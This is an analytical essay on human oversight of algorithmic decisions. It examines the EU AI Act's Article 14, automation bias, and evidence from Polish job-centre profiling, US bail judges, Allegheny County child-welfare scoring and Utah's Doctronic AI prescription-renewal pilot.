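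Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that meeting the AI Act's oversight duties does not rule out a breach of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 22 restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, unless a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person consents. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's highest court held that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender's decision depends decisively on it, even though the lender has the formal power to decide. An employer may therefore be unable to rely on a recruiter's approval of 996 out of 1,000 recommendations as a defence, especially if its logs record that most approvals took a few seconds.

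### Whether a provider can omit an override

The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" applies to all five abilities in paragraph 4, so it seems to let a provider omit one in some cases. For example, no one can review each action of software that balances a power grid in milliseconds. A provider could reasonably offer a stop control and a review of past actions instead. The draft standard's clause on real-time intervention suggests that its drafters expect such cases.

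The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" does not appear in paragraph 1 of Article 14, so whatever measures a provider leaves out, the remaining ones must still make oversight effective. A hiring tool hardly needs a stop button if the employer can stop using it, and the words "similar procedure" probably cover that. Removing the power to override a recommendation would be much harder to defend, because an override button costs little to provide and a wrongly rejected applicant may miss out on a job.

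A low rejection rate would be a poor reason to remove the ability to override, because the provider might have caused the low rate, for instance by hiding the applicant's CV behind three menus. Courts have not had to interpret the clause, since the duties do not apply yet. The safest reading is probably that a provider can omit an ability only if it can explain how people will still prevent the harm that ability addresses.

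### Why people want a human overseer

Article 14 can be defended on grounds of dignity as well as error-catching. Many people think an important decision about someone's life should involve a person who can consider their circumstances. A hiring tool compares an applicant with patterns in data about other people, and someone with a two-year gap in employment because of cancer treatment may reasonably want a person to consider the reason. This argument supports human oversight only if the recruiter reads the application. Approving it in five seconds may even be worse than openly automating the decision, because it gives the applicant a false impression that somebody paid attention.

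Accountability is another reason to require human oversight. An employer should not be able to blame its software for a discriminatory decision, and requiring a human overseer makes that excuse harder to use. But holding the employer liable for whatever the tool does could achieve much of this without anyone having to approve each recommendation, so accountability is a stronger argument for clear liability than for an override.

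The most convincing argument is that people need a way to contest a decision. The GDPR gives people a right to human intervention when a company relies on a contract or consent to justify an automated decision, and Article 86 of the AI Act gives them a right to an explanation of many decisions based on high-risk systems. Review after a complaint also avoids part of the vigilance problem. The applicant has already noticed a possible error and can supply facts the tool lacked, so the reviewer does not have to watch a long run of correct recommendations to catch one mistake. But this review helps only people who complain, and many rejected applicants never learn enough to suspect an error. The reviewer also has to act before the employer fills the job.

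### The duty to enable awareness

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that naming it will achieve much. Providers may try to meet the duty by just adding a warning to the manual, and a warning did little to help the students in Skitka's experiment.

Another problem is that Article 14 requires only the provider to enable awareness of automation bias, and Article 26 does not mention it. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but automation bias also depends on workload, training and how managers react to a rejection, all of which the deployer controls. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the two articles together, so that deployers share the duty for the conditions they control. This reading is sensible, but a deployer could dispute it until a court decides.

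They also identify a gap in the definition of high-risk systems. The Act exempts some tools that look for unusual patterns in decisions people have already made, provided the tools are not meant to replace or influence those decisions without proper human review. For example, a school might use software that flags a teacher whose marks differ from their earlier pattern. The teacher might then change fair marks because the software flagged them. The provider decides whether the exemption applies, and the Act's warning about automation bias does not cover exempt tools.

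Pressure to reduce automation bias could also go too far. A provider worried about fines might design the tool to express doubt about every recommendation, leading recruiters to reject many good ones. Those rejections would be wrong activations in the value formula, and much of the harm would fall on rejected applicants. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted some human error to keep people in charge. That choice is defensible, though applicants who lose jobs to mistaken overrides might object to it, and it is not stated in Article 14.

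They mainly propose that technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI. They describe testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias as a possible gold standard, but they expected lawmakers and standards bodies to be reluctant to require it everywhere. The draft standard's clause on such testing is therefore better than they had reason to expect. Its value will depend on whether providers must test real users under a normal workload, and whether they must change anything if the results are bad.

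### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) disputes twelve common assumptions about oversight, including that a system will hand over control in unusual cases and that overseers know what to do and have the power to do it.

Explaining a system's recommendations and letting overseers change its outputs may not be enough to meet the aims of Article 14. An explanation does not always help the overseer interpret a recommendation correctly. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. The clinicians chose less accurately when the software gave a wrong recommendation with a short, easily understood explanation. Managers can also keep overseers from using their formal authority. In Poland, employment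 advisers could change an algorithm's classification of job seekers, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it.

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. Setting them beside the AI Act shows where the law is weakest.

| Condition | Where the Act addresses it | How the hiring tool could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer has a means of intervening | Article 14 | Rejections do not reach the system that sends invitations |
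| The overseer has the necessary information | Article 14 | The recruiter sees a score but not the application |
| The overseer is free to overrule the system | Article 26, through "authority" and "support" | Managers penalise rejections |
| The overseer wants to prevent harm | Not directly | The employer pays recruiters for speed |

The last condition is hard to put into law because no regulator can order a recruiter to care about applicants. But regulators can inspect recruiters' pay and performance targets, which probably influence recruiters more than a training course does.

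The EDPS also recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations treat the system as if it were deciding alone. For the hiring tool, the employer would have to ask whether it would accept the tool's error rate if nobody reviewed the recommendations. This question is demanding but good, because it stops the employer from counting on recruiters to catch mistakes until it has evidence that they do.

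### How oversight can protect a bad system

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, makes a more fundamental objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people generally cannot perform the oversight these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies do harm, because requiring human oversight makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable. Agencies then adopt tools they would otherwise have to reject, and both vendors and agencies can avoid responsibility for the results.

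The EDPS cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments. Its providers relied on doctors to catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time or information to do so. Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX relied on pilots in much the same way.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when such a system fails, the human operator can take the blame despite having had little control. She compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her cases include Three Mile Island and Air France 447, where public attention fell heavily on the operators and pilots. The Tempe crash partly fits Elish's description, because prosecutors charged the safety driver and not Uber. But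 the driver had been looking at her phone, so she was not simply a scapegoat.

The AI Act partly addresses both criticisms. Providers cannot use oversight as a substitute for an accurate system, because the Act's other requirements still apply. Its duties and fines apply to providers and deployers, so a regulator would pursue the employer and not the recruiter. But an employer could still dismiss the recruiter whose name appears in the log. Investigators could reduce this risk by first establishing how much time, information and freedom the recruiter had, and only then considering personal fault.

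Green's objection applies to Article 14 if regulators accept a button and a warning as proof of oversight. If they instead demand evidence that overseers catch errors, the clause could expose bad systems, because a provider that failed to produce the evidence would have to improve the tool or withdraw it.

### Green's alternative

Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. Before a government agency could adopt an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and present empirical evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only after democratic approval.

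This puts the burden of proof in the right place. Article 27 of the AI Act contains a weaker version of the idea. Public bodies and some private deployers must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, describe their oversight measures and notify the regulator. They do not have to show that the oversight works, and the public has no vote.

The proposal could delay improvements because public approval takes time. A council that wants to replace a slow and biased manual process might keep using it for another two years while gathering evidence. The comparison should therefore include how well people decide without the algorithm, or the rule will favour existing practice however bad it is. Voters and elected councillors may also know little about error rates, so they would need independent experts to test an agency's claims.

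Green designed his proposal for governments, and it fits private hiring less well because an employer has no electorate. Workers' representatives could partly fill the electorate's role, but the AI Act requires employers only to inform them, and they represent current staff more than rejected applicants. An independent test of the hiring tool before sale and regular checks of the employer's decisions would probably be more practical. Regulators could require both without asking the recruiter to catch every mistake.

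## Officials and judges who can overrule an algorithm

Article 14 of the AI Act relies on people to overrule a system when it is wrong. Public agencies gave officials that power long before the Act, so researchers could check how often officials used it and, in a few places, whether decisions improved when they did.

### Poland's three profiles

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. People the software rated as moderately employable went into profile II and could apply for the widest range of training and subsidised work. The most employable went into profile I, which offered less. People in profile III could not join any regular programmes, and job centres hardly ever ran the special programmes meant for them.

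The software calculated a score from 24 questions. It filled in eight answers from existing records, such as the person's age, education and time out of work. A counsellor filled in the other sixteen during an interview, choosing from fixed lists that the unemployed person was not supposed to see. Each answer earned between zero and eight points, with more points for people who seemed harder to employ. The software added up the points for "distance from the labour market" and for readiness to work, weighted the totals and compared the result with fixed cut-offs.

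The labour ministry set the formula to put 20 percent of people in profile I, 60 percent in profile II and 20 percent in profile III, and later changed the target to 15, 70 and 15. It did not analyse what the people in each group needed or how likely they were to find work. The actual proportions were 2, 65 and 33 percent, according to HIIG, a German internet research institute. *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) concluded that the algorithm failed basic methodological standards, partly because its data were unreliable and its designers had misapplied a psychometric model.

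The counsellor formally made the final decision, according to a memorandum on a later bill in the Sejm, the lower house of Poland's parliament. But *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, cites ministry figures showing that counsellors changed only 0.58 percent of profiles. Later research put the share below 4 percent. About half of the counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so many knew how. The algorithm was so poor that its accuracy can hardly explain why they changed so few.

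Changing a profile took more effort than accepting it, because the counsellor had to type a justification. The ministry could check this justification, and the software displayed a warning that it registered every change. The EDPS noted that some local managers also discouraged or forbade changes. Counsellors also had little time to form a different opinion. In 2014 each was responsible for 234 unemployed people on average, and that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer.

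Counsellors could also influence the result without overruling it. The software listed 22 reasons why someone might find it hard to get work, but not homelessness or a criminal record. Some counsellors picked the closest answer, such as "too much competition". Others made sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III, whatever the automatic score. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that staff critical of the algorithm still hesitated to correct it openly and sometimes worked around it.

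The official override rate therefore understates how much counsellors influenced the results. Hidden changes were also harder to review than open ones, because counsellors left no written reason. Unemployed people could not easily challenge these changes either, since they did not see the recorded answers and had no separate right to appeal against the profile.

The scheme ended mainly because of a data protection problem. In June 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal accepted the lack of a separate appeal but struck down the provision on personal data, because a ministerial regulation rather than an act of parliament specified which data the job centres could use. The provision was due to lapse a year later. Flaszyńska (2020) attributes the decision to withdraw profiling to this ruling and to an evaluation carried out in job centres.

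### Bail judges who often overrule the algorithm

Judges in one American city overruled their algorithm far more often than the Polish counsellors did, but most of them made worse decisions as a result. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or outside it. The law there allowed judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. The algorithm scored each risk from one to six and recommended release or detention.

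The judges overrode 18 percent of the recommendations. They released 54 percent of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining and detained 12 percent of those it recommended releasing.

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. Otherwise, a very strict judge might see little misconduct simply by releasing few people. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. Overall, 15.9 percent of released defendants committed misconduct, so the difference is substantial.

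An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. The other 10 percent did better, so a person can improve on its recommendations. About 69 percent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random, though that estimate is rough, with a standard error of 14 percentage points.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and had similar experience, though they were less likely to be former police officers. The two groups seem to have differed mainly in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had committed a serious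 violent offence, although that case had almost no bearing on the risk posed by the next defendant.

Other aims, such as preventing violence or treating racial groups fairly, are unlikely to explain the judges' poor results. The researchers reran the analysis with violent offences alone, and again with each offence weighted by its cost to society, and found similar results. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to produce smaller racial disparities.

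The judges' working conditions are probably a more important limitation of the study. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing. The hearing itself generally lasted less than five minutes, and the judges typically asked the defendant no questions. The study is good evidence against quick overrides, but a judge who had more time and heard a proper defence argument might do better.

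Angelova and colleagues found that automatically following the algorithm at the same release rates would have prevented about 300 offences and missed court dates a year, but would also have removed the good overrides. Letting only the best judges overrule the algorithm would be difficult. A judge's performance in the first half of their cases helped predict performance in the second half, but the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably. Training judges to concentrate on the most useful information seems more practical, although the study did not test it.

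### Defendants who were never released

If a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out whether the judge was right, since a detained defendant cannot miss a court date or commit an offence outside jail. Researchers cannot assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score, because the judge may have detained them for a good reason that the score did not reflect.

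Angelova and colleagues could estimate the missing outcomes because the court assigned cases almost at random among the judges who might be on duty at a given time. The judges therefore dealt with similar groups of defendants, and some released nearly everyone. The misconduct rate among those lenient judges' defendants is a good estimate of what the rate would be if all judges released everyone.

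The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against their release rate and extended the line to a release rate of 100 percent. Suppose judges who release 80 percent of defendants see 16 percent misconduct, and judges who release 90 percent see 15.5 percent. The line reaches 15 percent when everyone is released. The researchers repeated this for the defendants at or below each risk score to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released exactly those people.

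The estimate for all defendants was 14.7 percent, lower than the 15.9 percent among people the judges released. The judges therefore seem to have detained people who were, on average, less risky than those they released.

Releasing everyone would still have increased total misconduct. Out of every 1,000 defendants, the judges released about 830, and about 132 of those committed misconduct. If the judges had released all 1,000, about 147 would have. The standard error of the estimate is one percentage point, so the increase could easily be 5 or 25 instead of 15.

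Without the near-random assignment, the researchers could only have made best-case and worst-case assumptions about every detained defendant, and the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 percent. A more cautious version of their method extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and made best-case and worst-case assumptions about the remaining defendants. Under that version, at least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

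Many other agencies would have the same problem. A Polish job centre could not observe how people in profile III would have done on a training course they were not allowed to take. Randomly assigning people to counsellors would have helped, but only if some counsellors had put nearly everyone on the course. The ministry would also have needed to decide what counted as a good outcome, such as holding a job a year later.

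### Faulty scores in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault created an unplanned test of human review. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each case from 1 to 20, based on the family's public records. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home was 18 or higher, the tool marked the case for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

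For more than a year, the tool received some wrong inputs, often zeros where the records contained other values. Most scores were still correct or close. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those staff had seen. They used 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction, leaving out cases in which staff had no choice.

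Staff investigated 66 percent of all cases that the tool marked as mandatory, but only 57 percent of those it had marked by mistake. They were therefore more likely to overrule a faulty mark, even though nobody had told them about the fault. The protection was limited, because staff still investigated more than half of the wrongly marked families.

Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the others. The county then offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated families in that range. This suggests staff had found families with real problems. But the county did not learn what an investigation would have found in the cases staff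 closed, so the comparison has the same gap as the bail data.

A "wrong" score here is only one that differed from what the tool should have calculated. Even the correct score could be a poor guide to a particular child's safety. The study therefore shows that people can notice bad data, but not that they can predict harm to children better than a working tool.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the staff's success. The staff heard the call themselves and could look up the original records, which did not contain the fault. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New staff who have always had a score may be less able to decide without one. The tool also gave no explanation for its scores. An explanation might have revealed the fault, but staff might equally have trusted the explanation and stopped checking the records.

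Staff in both places had to take an extra step to overrule the software. In Allegheny County they needed a supervisor's approval, yet they closed about a third of the mandatory cases. Polish counsellors only had to write a justification, but they almost never overruled the software. The extra step may therefore matter less than whether staff have enough information and time to disagree, and whether they expect trouble if they do.

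### Biased advice in hiring and lending

In Allegheny County, staff had a separate source of information that could expose a bad score. Discrimination is harder to notice because a biased recommendation about one applicant can look reasonable. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that tested whether human overseers would correct discrimination by an AI system. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory system or one programmed to be fair.

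Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants followed the advice in 55 percent of cases, whether or not it was biased. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the part of the research centre that ran the study, the fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not eliminate it. Participants' own prejudices still influenced their choices. Human review therefore failed to remove the unfair system's bias and reduced the fair system's benefit.

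In an earlier summary, the EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". This is compatible with the 55 percent figure if each decision was a choice between two options, because someone who never looked at the advice would agree with it about half the time. The participants were willing to disagree with the software, but they disagreed with fair advice as often as with biased advice, so their disagreement did little to protect applicants.

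In interviews afterwards, participants said they had put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The interviews also suggested that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation. An easier override button would not help people who are unsure what to correct. It would be more useful to tell recruiters, for example, to disregard a career break for childcare and to compare applicants on the same listed skills. But a recruiter who sees one application at a time still cannot detect a pattern across hundreds. An auditor with all the decisions is better placed to do that.

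### What an override rate can mean

A low override rate may mean that the algorithm is good, that reviewers are not paying attention, or that they expect trouble if they disagree. To tell these explanations apart, it helps to know what share of overrides are correct and what share of the algorithm's errors reviewers catch.

The table below uses invented numbers for four offices, each of which reviews 1,000 yes-or-no decisions. Overriding a correct decision creates a new error.

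| Office | Algorithm's errors | Overrides | Correct overrides | Errors caught | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good algorithm, careful reviewers | 10 | 10 | 8 (80%) | 80% | 4 |
| Inattentive reviewers | 100 | 10 | 1 (10%) | 1% | 108 |
| Reviewers who fear disagreeing | 100 | 10 | 9 (90%) | 9% | 92 |
| Confident but poor reviewers | 100 | 180 | 27 (15%) | 27% | 226 |

The first three offices all override 1 percent of the algorithm's decisions. In the first, the algorithm makes few errors and the reviewers catch most of them. In the second, the reviewers are inattentive and do no better than chance, since 10 percent of the algorithm's decisions are wrong and 10 percent of their overrides are correct. In the third, the reviewers are fearful and overrule the algorithm only in the most obvious cases. They are nearly always right when they do, but they probably notice many other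 errors and let them pass.

The confident reviewers catch more errors than the inattentive or fearful ones, but they more than double the total number of errors. If a wrong override does as much harm as an uncorrected error, review reduces harm only when more than half of the overrides are correct. The threshold is lower when uncorrected errors do more harm than wrong overrides. If missing a child in danger does nine times as much harm as a needless investigation, an override that starts an investigation is worthwhile when it has more than a 10 percent chance of being right.

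Calculating either figure requires knowing the correct answer, even for decisions that nobody overrode. An agency that examines only its overrides can calculate the share that were correct, but it can't find the errors its reviewers missed. In Allegheny County, the researchers recalculated scores and compared them with the originals. An agency could instead have experts judge a random sample of cases blind, as with the hiring tool. The same check would work for doctors who review an AI system's prescription renewals.

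Neither figure would have meant much in Poland, because the ministry had never defined which profile was right for a particular person. It had only chosen what share of people should end up in each profile. An expert could have judged whether someone would benefit from a training course, but might then have put 80 percent of people in profile II when the ministry wanted 60 percent.

Reviewers' personal interests also affect how often they override. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that bail judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their usual behaviour. The temporary fall in overrides probably had more to do with avoiding blame than with greater confidence in the algorithm.

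Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges worry less about a mistake when they can share responsibility for it with the algorithm. This can be useful if it frees a judge to release someone who should be released. But it may also lead judges to agree with a recommendation because agreeing is safer for them.

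*How Context Matters*, a later analysis of the Polish scheme, argues that reviewers' behaviour depends on policy, organisation, professional norms and technology as well as on their mental limits. An agency could test the effect of penalising overrides. The Polish ministry, for instance, could have removed the on-screen warning and the requirement for a written justification in half of its job centres, chosen at random. If overrides had then risen from 0.6 percent to, say, 5 percent, and most of the new ones had been correct, the result would have shown that the penalty was suppressing useful corrections. If the new overrides had been no better than chance, the counsellors would have needed more time, better information or training before more freedom to override could help.

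## Utah's test of prescription renewals without a doctor

Utah is testing whether it can remove the human reviewer from a medical decision entirely, whereas the Polish counsellors and American bail judges kept the power to overrule an algorithm. In January 2026 the state began letting Doctronic's AI system renew prescriptions. Doctors check every renewal at first, and the state plans to reduce their checks in stages if the AI proves safe. The FDA planned something similar for the sedation machine SEDASYS, but the manufacturer withdrew the machine before the studies were finished.

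The law normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with a company and its regulator to suspend a rule for a limited time, so that the state can learn whether to change it. Renewals are an attractive place to start because they are common and because people who run out of medicine can come to harm. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) puts them at roughly 80 percent of all medication activity.

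### How the AI handles a renewal

Patients upload an identity document and a selfie and pay $4, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, describes the remaining steps. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software checks the name and dose against a national pharmacy database. It then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, new illnesses and other medicines. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days and sends it to a pharmacy.

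The AI cannot prescribe a new drug or change a dose. The original list had 192 common medicines for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. It left out injections and controlled substances, which the law restricts because people may misuse them. The state later removed butalbital, a headache drug, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

The AI must pass a case to a doctor if the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the patient's information conflicts, the case is too complex, or the drug may be causing a complication. Patients can also ask for a doctor at any point. But the automatic rules cover only problems that the AI detects. Someone on a blood thinner may not know that black stools can mean bleeding, and will probably not mention them unless the AI asks.

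### When doctors would stop checking

The original agreement has three phases.

| Phase | Cases | What Doctronic's doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5 to 10 percent of renewals, each month |

Accounts of these numbers differ, partly because the state changed one of them. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the requirement was at first 250 prescriptions in total, but each group of medicines now has to reach 250 separately.

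Nolan (2026), in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn*, reported that the company planned to check a random 10 percent of cases after the first 250. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also describes phase two as a review of a 10 percent sample. But the agreement requires doctors to review every decision in phase two. The Utah Department of Commerce's letter to the state's medical board, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), also states that random sampling begins only in phase three.

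Counting renewals by group is safer, because 250 easy renewals of heartburn tablets no longer end the review of blood thinners. The groups may still be too broad. One of the nine classes in the original list contains both ibuprofen and prednisone, a steroid that can raise blood sugar and weaken bones. If the state uses these classes, the 250 renewals counted for that class could include hardly any for prednisone.

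Before the Office lets a group move from phase one to phase two, Doctronic must show that the AI is consistently safe. The agreement lists what to measure, including how often the AI approves a request and how often doctors agree with it, but sets no pass marks. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the Office is applying a fixed standard or adjusting it to fit the results. The FDA avoided this problem with SEDASYS by setting its limits in advance.

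The Office has since been stricter with pilots in which an AI diagnoses patients and starts treatment. At first, two independent doctors must approve every prescription. To advance, the AI must match doctors' decisions at least 95 percent of the time and never miss a case that its rules require it to refuse.

### The first five months

Fierce Healthcare reported results for the first five months as percentages, without giving the number of cases, and called the sample small. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and passed the rest to a doctor. The table scales the results to 1,000 requests.

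| Outcome | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| – First doctor agreed (91%) | about 655 |
| – First doctor wanted more information, but a second approved | about 43 |
| – Neither doctor approved | about 22 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor | 280 |
| – Doctor agreed with that decision (69%) | about 193 |
| – Doctor called it overly cautious (31%) | about 87 |

The first two groups of approvals together make up the 97 percent of recommendations that at least one doctor found appropriate. Doctronic would meet the Office's newer 95 percent rule on that figure, but not on the first doctors' 91 percent.

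The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk from its disagreements with doctors as ranging from none to minor-to-moderate. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found weaknesses, but the Office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

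The pilot appears to have grown slowly. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports, from company data, that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests from January to September. That is at most 26 percent, compared with 72 percent in the earlier results. Many patients may have given up or failed the identity check before the AI reached a recommendation.

Doctors were still reviewing every renewal in July 2026, when The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* reported that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. If only renewals that the AI completed count towards the threshold of 250, at most two groups of medicines could have reached it by the end of September. The pilot's first year ended in October, but Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026),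 published on 1 December, describes the pilot as still running.

### What agreement with doctors leaves out

The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, which wants the AI to advance. Their judgements may still be honest, but the state should not rely on them alone. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reported that there were no plans for an independent evaluation in March. The Office has since started one, and its findings should carry more weight than additional months of the company's own figures.

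The second doctor also saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so this extra review could raise the AI's score but not lower it. If a second doctor had also checked the 655 approvals in the table and objected to 5 percent of them, only about 86 percent of the AI's recommendations would have had the support of every doctor who saw them. Sending a random sample of approvals to a second doctor would make the comparison fairer.

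Doctors who see the AI's answer first may also defer to it, as many people did in the studies of automation bias. Doctronic could ask them to decide before seeing the recommendation, but they would still rely on the history the AI collected and might not notice that it had failed to ask something important. A doctor should therefore repeat the whole interview for some patients.

Agreement between the doctor and the AI also doesn't guarantee a good outcome for the patient. Both may renew a blood pressure drug for someone whose kidneys are failing if neither has seen a recent blood test. To find such cases, the state would have to follow patients for months and compare their hospital visits and side effects with those of similar people who renewed in the usual way. The Office has left most outcome measures for later phases, when doctors will be checking less. The 250 cases in each group are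 too few to reveal rare harms.

The evidence from before the launch was even weaker. Doctronic said its system matched clinicians 99.2 percent of the time, but that figure came from its own scientists' study of 500 urgent-care consultations. The study compared treatment plans for new complaints and did not test renewals.

Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors had found many of its referrals overly cautious. This might save doctors time, but an unnecessary referral usually takes a few minutes, whereas a wrong renewal can cause serious bleeding. The state should also restart the count of reviewed cases after any such change, because results from the more cautious version would be weak evidence of how well its replacement works.

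### The medical board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reports their argument that at every refill a doctor must reassess the patient, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the drug still works. Otherwise, they wrote, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that members had learned of the pilot from the news. He was especially worried about blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

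The state refused the next day. It replied that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, that the Office could change or cancel the pilot if it fell short of its safety benchmarks, and that the board's role was advisory. It also offered to share the results, and the two sides later set up a joint working group.

The state had a good case for continuing phase one, because suspension would have stopped the collection of evidence while protecting few patients. But its reply did not resolve the board's main objection, which applies most strongly once doctors stop reviewing renewals in advance. Stanford Law School adds that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for a check-up. If a patient renews online and misses a check-up where a doctor would have found cancer, the AI's agreement rate will not reflect the missed diagnosis.

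The board may also be overstating how carefully doctors usually reassess patients before renewing a prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that clinicians often work through queues of refill requests with little review of each one. It would be most useful to compare Utah's test with how doctors actually handle renewals, but nobody has good national data on that.

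### Renewing without the patient's health record

The Office wrote the 6 May memorandum to decide whether the AI should need access to a patient's health record. The pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient has collected. A health record may also show a new pregnancy, worsening kidney function, or a doctor's instruction to stop the drug.

The Office considered requiring either the record or a free telehealth appointment, encouraging patients to accept one and noting why any declined, or leaving the pilot unchanged. It recommended encouragement, partly because an estimated 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider and a requirement might shut them out. That concern seems overstated, since those patients could have taken the free appointment.

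Two of the Office's other reasons are also weak. It relied on doctors reviewing every renewal before the pharmacy received it, which happens only in phase one. It also wrote that the drug list excluded medicines needing routine laboratory monitoring, but the same memorandum proposed requiring laboratory results for blood thinners and for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug.

Those extra safeguards are the best part of the memorandum. Before renewing certain blood thinners, the AI would ask about signs of bleeding, recent painkillers and planned operations, and any case with a worrying answer would go to a doctor. Patients would also have to see a doctor after about 90 days and then twice a year. People on long-term prednisone would need a visit at 60 days and every three months afterwards. These safeguards would use doctors' time where the danger is greatest, and an examination can reveal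 facts that the AI and a remote reviewer would both miss.

### The human checks that would remain

In phase two, a doctor who finds a mistake the next day can still call the patient before they take most of a 90-day supply, but the agreement sets no deadline for the review. In phase three, monthly sampling would do little to protect individual patients, though it is better suited to finding common faults. If the AI issued 1,000 renewals a month and two were dangerous, a 10 percent sample would have about a 19 percent chance of including at least one.

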